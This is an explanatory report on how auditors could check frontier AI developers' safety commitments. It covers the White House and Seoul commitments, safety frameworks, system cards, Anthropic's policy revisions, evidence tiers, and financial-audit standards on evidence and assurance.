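# Evidence for auditing AI developers' safety commitments

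## Safety commitments, published reports and audits

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, have made safety commitments, which are promises to governments and the public to limit the risks of those models. They have promised to test models for dangerous abilities, withhold a model if its risks are too high, protect models from theft, and report on how they did these things. The companies also publish documents that describe their tests and precautions, and anyone who wants to know whether they kept their commitments can start by reading these. An auditor could also ask for internal records, interviews with staff, and a chance to test the model. How much an auditor can learn from the published documents alone matters in practice, because getting any other evidence costs money and usually requires the company's cooperation.

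### Where the commitments come from

The first set dates from July 2023, when President Biden called seven companies to the White House. In its fact sheet for the day, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House named Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September and Apple joined in July 2024, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

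The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (September 2023) contains eight commitments. Signatories agree to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find failures, and to have outsiders do the same. They will share information about risks with one another and with governments. They will protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it. They will reward people who report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish a report on every significant new model. They will also research societal risks and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

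The scope of the commitments changed between the two rounds. In July they applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4, so a company that trailed the leaders could have released its next model without being bound by them. From September they applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House set up no mechanism to monitor what the companies did or to tell the public about it. The commitments are still in place, at least formally. The companies meant them to last until regulation on the same issues came into force, and they outlasted Biden's executive order on AI, which the government later rescinded.

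Later in 2023 the UK government asked frontier developers to publish their safety policies, and described promising practices for them in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including firms from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates, signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. A safety framework sets thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and states what the company will do when a model reaches them. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not bring its risks below the thresholds.

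Near the end of the Seoul text, the companies promise to be open about how they carry out their other commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They also promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help judge whether a company's framework is adequate and whether the company follows it, so a company could meet this promise by saying that no outsiders are involved.

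METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve were among the twenty Seoul signatories at that time. Of the other eight, 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published no framework, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The twelve frameworks differ a good deal. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight.

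Counts like these go out of date quickly because companies rewrite their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* archives nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, including two from April 2026. Anyone checking Anthropic's conduct must first establish which version applied on the relevant date. Newer versions tend to be fuller, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an advocacy group's report card on AI companies, still finds that frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clarity about who makes decisions.

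Legislators have begun to build on these documents in California's Senate Bill 53 and in the European Union's AI Act, with its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. A large developer in California must now comply with its own published framework, so a commitment it once made voluntarily can become a legal duty.

### What the developers publish

A company writes its safety framework first, before it develops the models the framework will cover, and the same framework applies to all of them. On its own, the framework is evidence only of what the company intended to do.

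A developer publishes a system card with a particular model to describe the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. Some companies still use the older name, model card. Under the White House text, a report on a new model should include the safety evaluations, the limits of the model's performance, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Findings about dangerous capabilities are exempt if publishing them would be irresponsible.

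"Transparency report" is a looser term. In the White House text, it means the report on a new model, which is the same as a system card. Wang and colleagues use it for a report that a company would publish six months after making its commitments, to show what it had done about each. The document closest to this second kind is OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), published before the Paris summit. In it, OpenAI writes of its "rigorous internal processes, external collaborations, transparent reporting", but readers have little way to check such a general claim.

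Risk reports are more recent than system cards. A system card mostly describes a model, whereas a risk report presents the developer's argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, a comparison of several developers' documents, describes Anthropic's framework as especially public-facing about risk reports and outside reviewers' comments on them.

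Finally, an incident report is a developer's account of something that went wrong. Developers publish some of these reports and file others with an authority. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a plan for auditing AI companies, lists incident reports filed with authorities among the public sources an auditor should read, but outsiders can use a filing only if the authority releases it.

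The developer writes all five. Outside testers contribute, and system cards often contain their findings, but the developer chooses what to include.

### Evaluation, review and audit

People use "safety commitment", "published report" and "audit" loosely, but one example shows how they differ. In its Preparedness Framework, which METR quotes, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until the associated risks "are sufficiently minimized". A model is High in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 could. Suppose OpenAI releases a model and states in the system card that the model is High in biology and that the safeguards are good enough.

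An evaluation tests a model or its safeguards. A tester might give novices a laboratory planning task, some with the model and some without, and compare the results. Or they might spend a week trying to persuade the released model to give forbidden help. Such tests may show that the model is dangerous or that its safeguards can be bypassed, but they don't show what the company knew and did before the release.

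In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether a company did what its safety framework commits it to. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a review could work. For a model release, the reviewer would check whether staff classified the model beforehand, which safeguards were running on the day, and who decided that they were sufficient. At the time of writing, Homewood and colleagues knew of two companies that had committed to commissioning such reviews, Anthropic and the Emirati firm G42.

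OpenAI could pass a compliance review with a bad framework. The High threshold might be misplaced, so that a model just below it already gives too much help, or safeguards that the company calls sufficient might not hold up against a patient attacker. An adequacy review covers these possibilities by assessing whether the framework and the company's application of it are good enough to control the risk. A company might also break a strict framework and still release a safe model. Each verdict therefore needs to be labelled as one on compliance or adequacy, or readers will take "the company followed its policy" to mean "the model is safe".

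An audit can cover all of this. ISO, the international standards body, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far an organisation fulfils the audit criteria. This definition is in general use, and the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces it in its glossary entry *Audit*. An audit differs from the others in its method, its independence and its aim of reaching a conclusion that other people can rely on. Auditors also state how much confidence they offer, usually as "limited" or "reasonable" assurance.

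The AI literature has no settled definition of "audit." Homewood and colleagues use "review" for a check against a company's own voluntary policy, and reserve "audit" for more formal work that gives more assurance and often checks compliance with a legal duty. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as requiring access to non-public information, so an assessment based only on published documents would not qualify. Their broader definition of an audit has no such requirement. Neither definition establishes what an auditor could conclude from published documents alone.

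Whatever it is called, the work needs a claim, a criterion to judge the claim against, and evidence. Here the claim is that OpenAI released the model only after minimising its biological risk. The criterion is the sentence in the framework, in the version that applied on the release date.

Commitments often have criteria that are too vague to audit reliably. "Sufficiently minimized" has no number attached, so two honest auditors could disagree about whether OpenAI had met it, even with access to all of the company's files. Homewood and colleagues give a similar example from OpenAI's first framework, where the company called its own thresholds "speculative". They suggest that a reviewer may have to report that compliance with such a commitment is impossible to determine. Internal documents might help if the company has defined its terms there, but if it never defined them, more access would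 not resolve the vagueness.

ISO's definition of audit evidence covers records, statements of fact and other information that are relevant to the audit criteria and verifiable. (*Audit evidence*, by the European Union Agency for Railways, quotes this definition from the 2018 edition of ISO's auditing guidelines. ISO published a new edition, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), in May 2026.) Because the definition includes statements of fact, a system card can qualify even though the company wrote it, provided that its contents are relevant and someone can verify them.

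### The case for starting from existing reports

Reading published reports costs little, because they already exist and an auditor can begin without an appointment. A full review takes up the time of managers, engineers and lawyers, and the reviewer charges by the hour. Some of that expense is the same whatever the scope, so Homewood and colleagues think smaller developers may be unable to afford reviews.

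Reading published documents also exposes no secrets, unless the company made a mistake when it published them. An auditor with access to a company's systems is one more person who could leak or misuse what is there. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020 that came about through third parties. In one case they describe, an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a misconfiguration during a compliance review of cloud security and later used it to access data held by the bank Capital One. For an AI developer, the worst case is the theft of model weights.

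Wang and colleagues compared sixteen companies on the same thirty indicators, using only what the companies had chosen to publish. They argue that this method is fairer because each company controls what counts for or against it. Anyone can repeat the comparison, which is not true of a confidential review. Anthropic, itself a developer, makes a similar argument in *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, writing that publishing safety frameworks lets the public and policymakers tell responsible practices from irresponsible ones. However, companies do not all report the same things, which limits how well they can be compared.

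A weakness of all this evidence is that the company under examination wrote it. Brundage and colleagues describe this as companies "checking their own homework". They also say that public documents rarely contain enough about the conditions of a test, or about whether its result holds outside the test, and that readers cannot tell whether the company softened or left out bad findings. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies and would presumably get more work if audits became common, but their criticisms are easy to check against any system card.

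When a company publishes no evidence that it kept a commitment, it might have broken the commitment, or it might have kept it and had good reason to say little. The Seoul text lets companies withhold information that would be risky or commercially damaging to publish, and for some commitments that is most of the evidence. For example, a detailed description of how a developer guards its model weights would help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept that a company may keep a commitment and publish nothing to show it. They also note that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof. That is slightly too generous, since in the first commitment the companies also promise to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures.

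Homewood and colleagues put system cards and blog posts in the lowest of their four tiers of sources, together with organisation charts and board minutes. They think a review based only on these sources would give limited assurance, because the auditor would have no logs, internal messages or process documents to compare with the company's account. That judgement applies to frameworks as a whole, but a framework contains many different promises, and some of them leave public evidence that the company does not control. Anyone can check online whether a report came out on the day of a release, but not whether the safeguards were sufficient or who inside the company thought so at the time.

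## What proof each kind of commitment needs

Before an auditor can look for evidence that a company kept a promise, they have to decide what keeping it would involve. Homewood and colleagues call this step operationalization, by which they mean turning a broad commitment into points that a reviewer can observe and score. They describe three ways to do it, which need different amounts of evidence.

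### Three ways to make a commitment checkable

The simplest approach is to grade the framework as written. The reviewer marks each commitment, such as "solicit internal and external feedback on the capabilities report", as pass or fail, or as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant. Outsiders can easily follow the grades because they can read the commitment behind each one, and there is no cost of translating the commitments into separate audit criteria. But the grade depends on how the reviewer interprets the commitment. For example, reviewers might disagree about whether one email to a friendly professor counts as external feedback. A grade without an explanation also gives the company little help in improving its processes.

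A company can instead translate its framework into controls, which are policies, processes or technical measures that change a risk. It first lists its objectives, the outcomes needed to keep each commitment. Then it finds or designs controls to support each objective and puts them in place before the review. The reviewer tests a random sample of the controls and notes any deviations.

Homewood and colleagues give a mock example in which the objective is to keep a safety case accurate after a model's release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The five controls for this objective are two named staff members who monitor the safety case, an escalation procedure for the engineer on call, a system for sorting user feedback, a quarterly review of the threats, and a meeting after each release. A reviewer can answer yes or no to whether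 each control is in place.

Staff find controls easier to follow than vague requirements, and the reviewer can tell the company exactly which control failed. Auditors in finance and technology already work this way, so AI auditors can borrow existing standards. But controls are expensive to write, the company may have to revise them for the next review, and rigid ones are hard to adapt to new risks. They are also only a proxy for the objective, since a company could hold every meeting and sort every complaint while its safety case was wrong. Because the company, or a firm it pays, normally writes the controls, an auditor should check that they fairly represent the promise before testing any of them.

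The remaining method grades the maturity of a company's processes from 1 (reactive) to 5 (optimized). For a commitment to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities, level 1 means the company does little or no forecasting. At level 3, the usual target, it has a fully described process that it follows consistently, and managers use the forecasts in their decisions. At level 5, its forecasts are as good as those of the best human forecasters, and a reviewer can recalculate their accuracy. This method works for complicated or poorly defined processes and encourages the company to keep improving them. However, it is costly and can draw attention away from problems that need a single fix. Homewood and colleagues think it probably goes further than a compliance review needs to, because only one level marks the line between compliance and noncompliance.

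Someone who has only system cards and blog posts will usually have to grade the framework as it stands, because assessing controls requires more detailed information. This matters little for a promise to publish something, but for a promise about how staff run a safeguard, they must judge the vaguest form of the commitment with the least evidence.

### Four tiers of information

Homewood and colleagues divide evidence into four tiers: structural, procedural, operational and technical. Structural evidence is about how a company intends to govern itself. It includes system cards and other published documents, organization charts, board minutes, signed statements by management, interviews with senior executives and earlier internal reviews. A reviewer can use this evidence to work out who is formally responsible for what, but will probably not notice if daily practice has drifted from the policy.

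Procedural sources cover how the company carries out its policies. They include internal process documents, reports on experiments or incidents, approval emails, request tickets and interviews with the people who run a process. A reviewer can use them to confirm that a control exists and to trace a particular event, such as a model release, from request to final approval. These sources won't show habits that nobody wrote down. Staff who expect a reviewer to read their messages may also move sensitive conversations elsewhere.

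Reviewers gather operational evidence by watching people work or asking them about their work. They might interview staff, sit in on meetings, ask outside experts whether the company really consulted them, or do a walkthrough, in which they follow a workflow from start to finish and note who does each step. They can then find out, for example, that staff skip a control that exists on paper when a deadline is close.

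Technical sources come from the models and the systems that run them. They include full evaluation results, monitoring dashboards, system logs, the reviewer's own tests, and access to the model through an API, the interface that other software uses to send it requests. Reviewers can use these sources to compare safety claims with data from the system itself, which Homewood and colleagues think gives the highest assurance. These sources also carry the greatest risk of exposing trade secrets, and auditors may lack the expertise or computing power for some of the tests. Homewood and colleagues class only API access as public in this tier.

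A test score belongs to the technical tier when it appears in the company's full evaluation results, where an auditor can see how the company arrived at it. The same score belongs to the structural tier when it appears in a system card, because the card is a public statement and the auditor has to take the method largely on trust.

The best evidence for a claim sometimes comes from a lower tier. Board minutes are in the lowest tier, but they are about the best proof that a board approved a release, and an auditor could not learn this from access to the model's weights. The auditor therefore has to start with the claim and work out what records would exist if it were true.

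### Six kinds of commitment

Most promises in safety frameworks fall into six groups. The table gives the minimum evidence that would prove a promise in each group was kept, assuming its wording is clear enough to check.

| Commitment | Least evidence that would prove it | Does a published report supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a document by a deadline | The document and an independent record of when it appeared | Yes, unless the deadline runs from an event inside the company |
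| Test a model before release | Dated test records that identify the model version and the test conditions | In part: usually the result, seldom the records |
| Add safeguards once a model crosses a threshold | The dated decision on the threshold, the settings of the released system, and tests of the safeguard | In part: a description, which outsiders can supplement by testing the public model |
| Protect model weights | Access settings and logs, and an independent test of the defences | No: at most a description or a certificate |
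| Follow internal governance rules | Dated approvals or minutes that identify the decision | Rarely: usually the rules and the company's word that it followed them |
| Report incidents | The internal incident log, compared with the reports the company sent out | No: a report proves that the company disclosed one incident, but not that it disclosed them all |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has examples of most of these. The company promises a risk report every three to six months, which anyone can check from the publication dates. It also promises to publish a discussion of an internal model's effect on the risks within 30 days of determining that the model belongs in those reports. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic met this deadline, because they can see when the discussion comes out but not when the company made the determination.

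Anthropic promises classifier guards "at least as robust" as its first ones for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. These guards are filters that block dangerous requests and answers. An outsider can attack the current filters through the public product. A successful attack is some evidence against the promise if the original filters would have stopped it. A failed attack proves less, and it is a statistical question how many failures would be enough to show that Anthropic kept the promise. The direct proof would be a comparison of the old and new filters against the same attacks, but only Anthropic can run or permit that comparison.

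Evidence on security is the hardest to publish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on model weight security, but any such section is the company's own account. Homewood and colleagues note that Anthropic also holds a certificate for ISO 27001, an information security standard, and this comes from an outside party. But the certificate covers how a company manages information security in general, and would not establish that the weights are safe from copying by a determined state. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Without a list of the issues, a reader can't tell how many put the weights at risk. An auditor would want that list, and would want to retest a sample of the fixes.

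For governance commitments, an auditor can combine public and internal evidence. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, must approve every risk report. If the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models (marginal risk), the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another governing body, must also approve the report. Anyone can judge from the published report how much it relies on that argument, and so whether the extra approvals were necessary. The auditor then needs only the dated approvals from inside the company.

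To audit a commitment on incident reporting, an auditor needs evidence that the record of incidents is complete. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises to investigate them, document its findings and update the board every quarter. When it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it promises to tell the board promptly and "may provide public notice". Because public notice is optional, outsiders who hear of no breaches can't conclude that there were none. The auditor therefore needs the file of reports. If the file is empty, the auditor also needs to interview employees to find out whether they know about the reporting channel and trust it.

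### A worked example

Suppose a developer promises to test each model for cyber capability before release and, if a model is above threshold T, to release it only with safeguard S and the approval of the board. On 10 June it releases a model. In the system card, which it publishes the same day, it gives a score above T and writes that S is in place and that the board approved the release. An auditor should split this into five claims:

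1. The developer tested the version that it released.
2. The test could detect a capability at the level of T.
3. The developer had the result before the release.
4. S was running when the model went out.
5. The company has a record of the board's approval.

Developers often adjust a model after the first round of tests, so the score might belong to an earlier version. To check this, the auditor needs an identifier that appears in both the test record and the release record. One option is a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short string computed from a file that in practice changes whenever the file does. If the two hashes don't match, the auditor has to find out what changed and why the developer thought the old result still held. Rerunning the test on the released model is useful for showing what the model can do, but it doesn't show that the developer tested it in time.

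The hardest claim to prove is that the test could detect T. A capable model may score badly because the testers gave it too little time or left out a tool that any attacker would have. The auditor needs the tasks, the tools, the computing budget, the scoring rules and the transcripts, and some reason to think a model at T would reach the score the developer treats as T. Results from skilled people on the same tasks would help. In this case the model scored above T, so an insensitive test did no harm. If it had scored below T, the developer would have needed neither the safeguard nor the approval, and skipping them would have been justified only if the test could detect T.

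Public evidence can nearly settle the timing. If an archived copy of the system card from 10 June contains the score, the developer had the score by then. But if the developer gave the model to selected customers in May, the auditor also needs to know how the framework defines "release" and the date on the test record.

A test of the public model in July could find S working even if S was off on 10 June or missing from one of the routes by which customers reach the model, such as a cloud provider's service. Some customers may also be exempt. Anthropic's policy, for example, allows exemptions from the classifier guards for trusted users. The proof is the settings and logs for every route on the day of release, together with the list of exemptions.

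For the approval, the auditor wants minutes or a signed resolution, dated before the release and naming the model. A letter written by management afterwards is weaker evidence. The commitment doesn't require the directors to look at the test results, so a record of a two-minute discussion that ended in approval would prove the claim. Whether two minutes is long enough is a question for an adequacy review.

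The auditor's conclusion about 10 June may not hold for long. Brundage and colleagues point out that changes to a model, its surrounding software or how people use it can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state explicitly the conditions under which each finding holds and to treat it as expired once those conditions fail. If the developer replaced S with a new version in August, the auditor would have to test the new version.

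### Vague wording

T and S are definite, but real commitments are often looser, and some are so loose that a company couldn't break them. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 policy, in which the company wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic would have complied whether or not it asked anyone. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing such clauses with if-then commitments that name the conditions under which the company must consult an expert. They also suggest that reviewers end each review with a list of the commitments that need a clearer definition.

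Companies sometimes have a good reason to be less specific. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced several details of its testing method, including a figure of 1% of compute for elicitation (drawing out a model's best performance), with a general requirement to match the effort that adversaries would be likely to make. Anthropic explained in the changelog of its 2026 policy that specific methods can go out of date as research advances. The change may well improve the tests, but it makes them harder to audit. An auditor could check the 1% figure against computing records, but judging the likely effort of adversaries takes an expert, and experts may disagree.

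A numerical threshold can still be unclear. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which Anthropic would treat as crossed once a model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Applying it requires measuring AI progress and estimating how much the model contributed. Anthropic reworded the threshold in April 2026 and again in July. In version 3.4, Anthropic says it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall rate stayed constant or slowed. It adds that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

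The difficulty became public that November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents from Anthropic. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, in an amendment to its prospectus for investors, it wrote that it had determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Still, an auditor who relied on the system card would have recorded the threshold as not met, and one who relied on the prospectus would have recorded it as met. To judge whether the threshold was met, an auditor would need to know whether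 the commitment was about the single model or the direction of the research, and to see the forecasts behind the determination.

### When a company changes its commitments

A company can also rewrite a promise before anyone audits it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) calls the policy a public promise that the company would not train or release a model that could do catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risks acceptable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the blunter original wording, in which Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures.

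Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in force from 24 February 2026, has no such general pledge. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically accelerate research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions match theirs. Both promises depend on facts about other companies that Anthropic concedes it will often be unable to establish, and an auditor with full access to Anthropic's files might be unable to establish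 them either.

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong precautions, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

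Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement of the new version. It said that governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and that some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company alone. RAND, a research organization, had called its highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". The thresholds had also turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than Anthropic expected. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not enough to show that the risk was high. A long trial that Anthropic supported in a real laboratory also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

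If Anthropic's own staff, with full access to the models, couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, an outside auditor would probably have had to report the same uncertainty.

Reactions to the change were mixed. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, point out that a footnote to the old pledge allowed Anthropic to lower its precautions if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent precautions. They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would have obliged it to pay for expensive safeguards or even to pause. Their view of the change went from rather negative to more positive, mainly because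 of the new risk reports and a public list of safety goals. They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways past its safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marks the goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early, after the company compared its automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. The company had decided in advance to judge success by whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate". This criterion is specific enough to check, but an auditor would need both sets of findings.

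A company can still pause after dropping a pledge to do so. In April 2026 Anthropic added to its policy that it would "strongly consider" a pause even in cases the policy doesn't cover. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Mathur adds that the company had postponed training its next model from November to January, and that Amodei said no safety or security incident prompted the decision. The company's computing records could confirm the delay, but they would not show that it had kept a promise unless one of the conditions for a compulsory delay also applied.

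The version of the policy that counts is the one in force on the day of a decision, so an auditor may need more than one version to judge a single model. For a model in training in January 2026 and released in April, the auditor would need version 2.2 for the early training decisions and version 3.1 or 3.2 for the release. Anthropic revised the policy four times between 24 February and 8 July, so its yearly compliance review may have to cover several versions.

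A small revision to a policy can change whether the same act complies. Until July, Anthropic's policy required it to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who held regular clearance. Version 3.4 requires it to share them with at least 200 employees. Sharing a report with only 250 of the eligible staff would have broken the policy in June but complied with it in August. Version 3.4 also lets a risk report's coverage end up to 30 days before publication, so an auditor should not treat the absence of a very recent event as an omission.

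An audit limited to the current version of a company's policy would miss promises dropped from earlier ones. Auditors can avoid this by listing the promises that the company has weakened or removed since the last audit, next to their verdict on the ones that remain. Anthropic's list of versions makes this easier for versions 3.1 to 3.3 by linking to redlines, which are copies with the changes marked. It has no redline for version 3.0, and the changelog entry for that version is two sentences long, one of which refers readers to the announcement. To find out exactly what happened to the pledge to pause, an auditor has to compare the old and new policies.

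## When an auditor can rely on a company's own report

Financial auditors work largely from documents that their client wrote, such as its ledgers and accounts, so they have had to settle when they can rely on such documents and what else they need when they can't. Their standards cover financial statements and don't bind anyone who audits AI safety claims, but system cards raise the same problem, and most of the rules carry over.

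### What counts as enough evidence

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the main international standard on evidence, ISA 500. National regulators issue their own versions, such as the UK Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 500 (Updated January 2020)* (2020) and IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 500 (Updated October 2023)* (2023). In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has a similar standard, *AS 1105*. The international text will probably change soon. A draft in the IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) has stronger requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable. The target date for the final version is the last quarter of 2027, according to the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026).

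Under ISA 500, an auditor needs evidence that is both sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and the auditor needs more where the risk of a false statement is higher and less where the evidence is better. Appropriateness is the quality of evidence, which depends on its relevance to the claim and its reliability. The FRC warns that more evidence may not make up for poor evidence. For example, if a developer repeats one test score in its system card, a blog post and a letter to a regulator, the auditor still has evidence from only one test.

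Evidence can be accurate and still irrelevant. In the FRC's example, an auditor can check whether a company has overstated what it owes by looking at the unpaid bills on its books. Bills missing from the books would understate what it owes, so to find those the auditor has to look elsewhere, for instance at later payments or suppliers' statements. Similarly, an auditor could confirm every test result in a system card and learn nothing about a worrying result that the developer left out. To find the omission, the auditor would need a list of all the tests the developer ran, from a source such as its computing logs. The PCAOB adds that relevance also depends on timing and level of detail. An average score over a hundred tasks may not help an auditor check a claim about the five most dangerous ones.

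The FRC lists auditors' rules of thumb for judging how reliable evidence is, and warns that they have important exceptions. Evidence is more reliable when it comes from an independent source outside the company. Internal evidence is more reliable if the company has effective controls over how staff prepare it. What auditors see for themselves is better than what they infer or hear from others, a written record is better than an oral account, and an original is better than a copy. A system card does rather badly by these rules because, although it is in writing, the company wrote it, and it summarizes the original test records instead of reproducing them. One exception is that an independent source may be unreliable if it doesn't know enough, so a developer's own biologists may be better judges of a model than an outsider who tried a few prompts.

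Auditors may use information that the company produced, but they have to check that it is accurate, complete and detailed enough for their purpose. Suppose a developer supplies a list of its model releases and the auditor checks ten of them for board approval. The check proves little if the developer left the unapproved releases off the list. An auditor who picks the ten biggest releases also can't generalize the results to the rest.

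Specialists produce much of a system card. ISA 500 uses the term "management's expert" for a specialist, such as an actuary or a valuer, whose work a company uses in its accounts. The auditor has to consider the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity, understand the work, and decide whether it supports the claim. (A separate standard, ISA 610, covers the work of a company's internal auditors.) A developer's evaluation team would fit the description of a management's expert, and the FRC considers that auditors can't ordinarily treat an expert on the payroll as more objective than other employees. An outside testing firm is less closely tied to the developer, but if the developer commissioned the firm's tests for its own system card, the firm is also a management's expert, and the auditor shouldn't count it as an independent source. The same firm's public leaderboard could count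 as independent, provided the developer had no influence over it.

Outside findings often reach the auditor through the company, which gives the company a chance to edit them. The PCAOB's *Release No. 2025-004* (2025) sets an explicit rule on this for American auditors, covering financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. When a company passes on electronic information from an outside source, the auditor must understand where it came from and how the company received, maintained and processed it, and must also do some testing. Someone auditing an AI developer who reads an outside tester's conclusions in a system card could follow the same principle by asking the tester for the original report.

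### What management's word is worth

Auditors question managers and may ask them to confirm their answers in a signed statement, known as a written representation. Under ISA 500, asking questions isn't normally enough to show that the accounts contain no significant error or that a control works, but it may reveal an error, for instance when a manager admits to one. System cards are similar, since a developer has an obvious interest in saying that its filters work. An admission that they failed a test is more credible because it is embarrassing, though the failure may still be worse than the developer reports.

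A written representation is still only a claim by the company, but it can cover points that the system card leaves vague, and a named person stakes their reputation on it. If a manager refuses to sign one, the FRC treats the refusal as evidence too. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company denies them access without adequate justification.

Many safety commitments are statements of intent, and the FRC accepts that there may be little evidence to support these. It suggests looking at how often managers have carried out their stated intentions, what reasons they give, and whether they are able to do what they say. If a developer promises to pause training when a model crosses a threshold, the auditor could check whether it kept similar promises before and whether anyone there has the authority to stop a training run. A poor record or a lack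 of authority would be a good reason to doubt the promise. A good record would make it more believable, but the developer may never have faced a decision as expensive as this one.

Support from a second source adds the most when that source is independent of the company. If two sources disagree, the auditor must decide what further work would resolve the disagreement and whether the disagreement affects other evidence. For example, the auditor would need to do this if a developer wrote in a system card that a model was below a threshold but told its investors that the model had crossed it. Auditors also have to avoid looking only for agreement. According to the IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025), the revised standard on fraud requires auditors to design procedures that favour neither evidence for management's claims nor evidence against those claims.

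### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors usually give one of two levels of assurance, limited or reasonable, and reasonable is the higher. In a financial audit, reasonable assurance means the auditor has enough good evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong opinion to an acceptably low level, though not to zero.

The international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial statements is ISAE 3000, available for instance as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 (Revised)* (2022). AuditXYZ's *ISAE 3000*, a short guide, explains how the wording of the auditor's conclusion differs between the two grades. With reasonable assurance, the auditor makes a positive statement, such as "the developer tested the model before release, as its framework requires", whereas with limited assurance, the auditor might say that "nothing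 has come to our attention" to suggest that the developer didn't.

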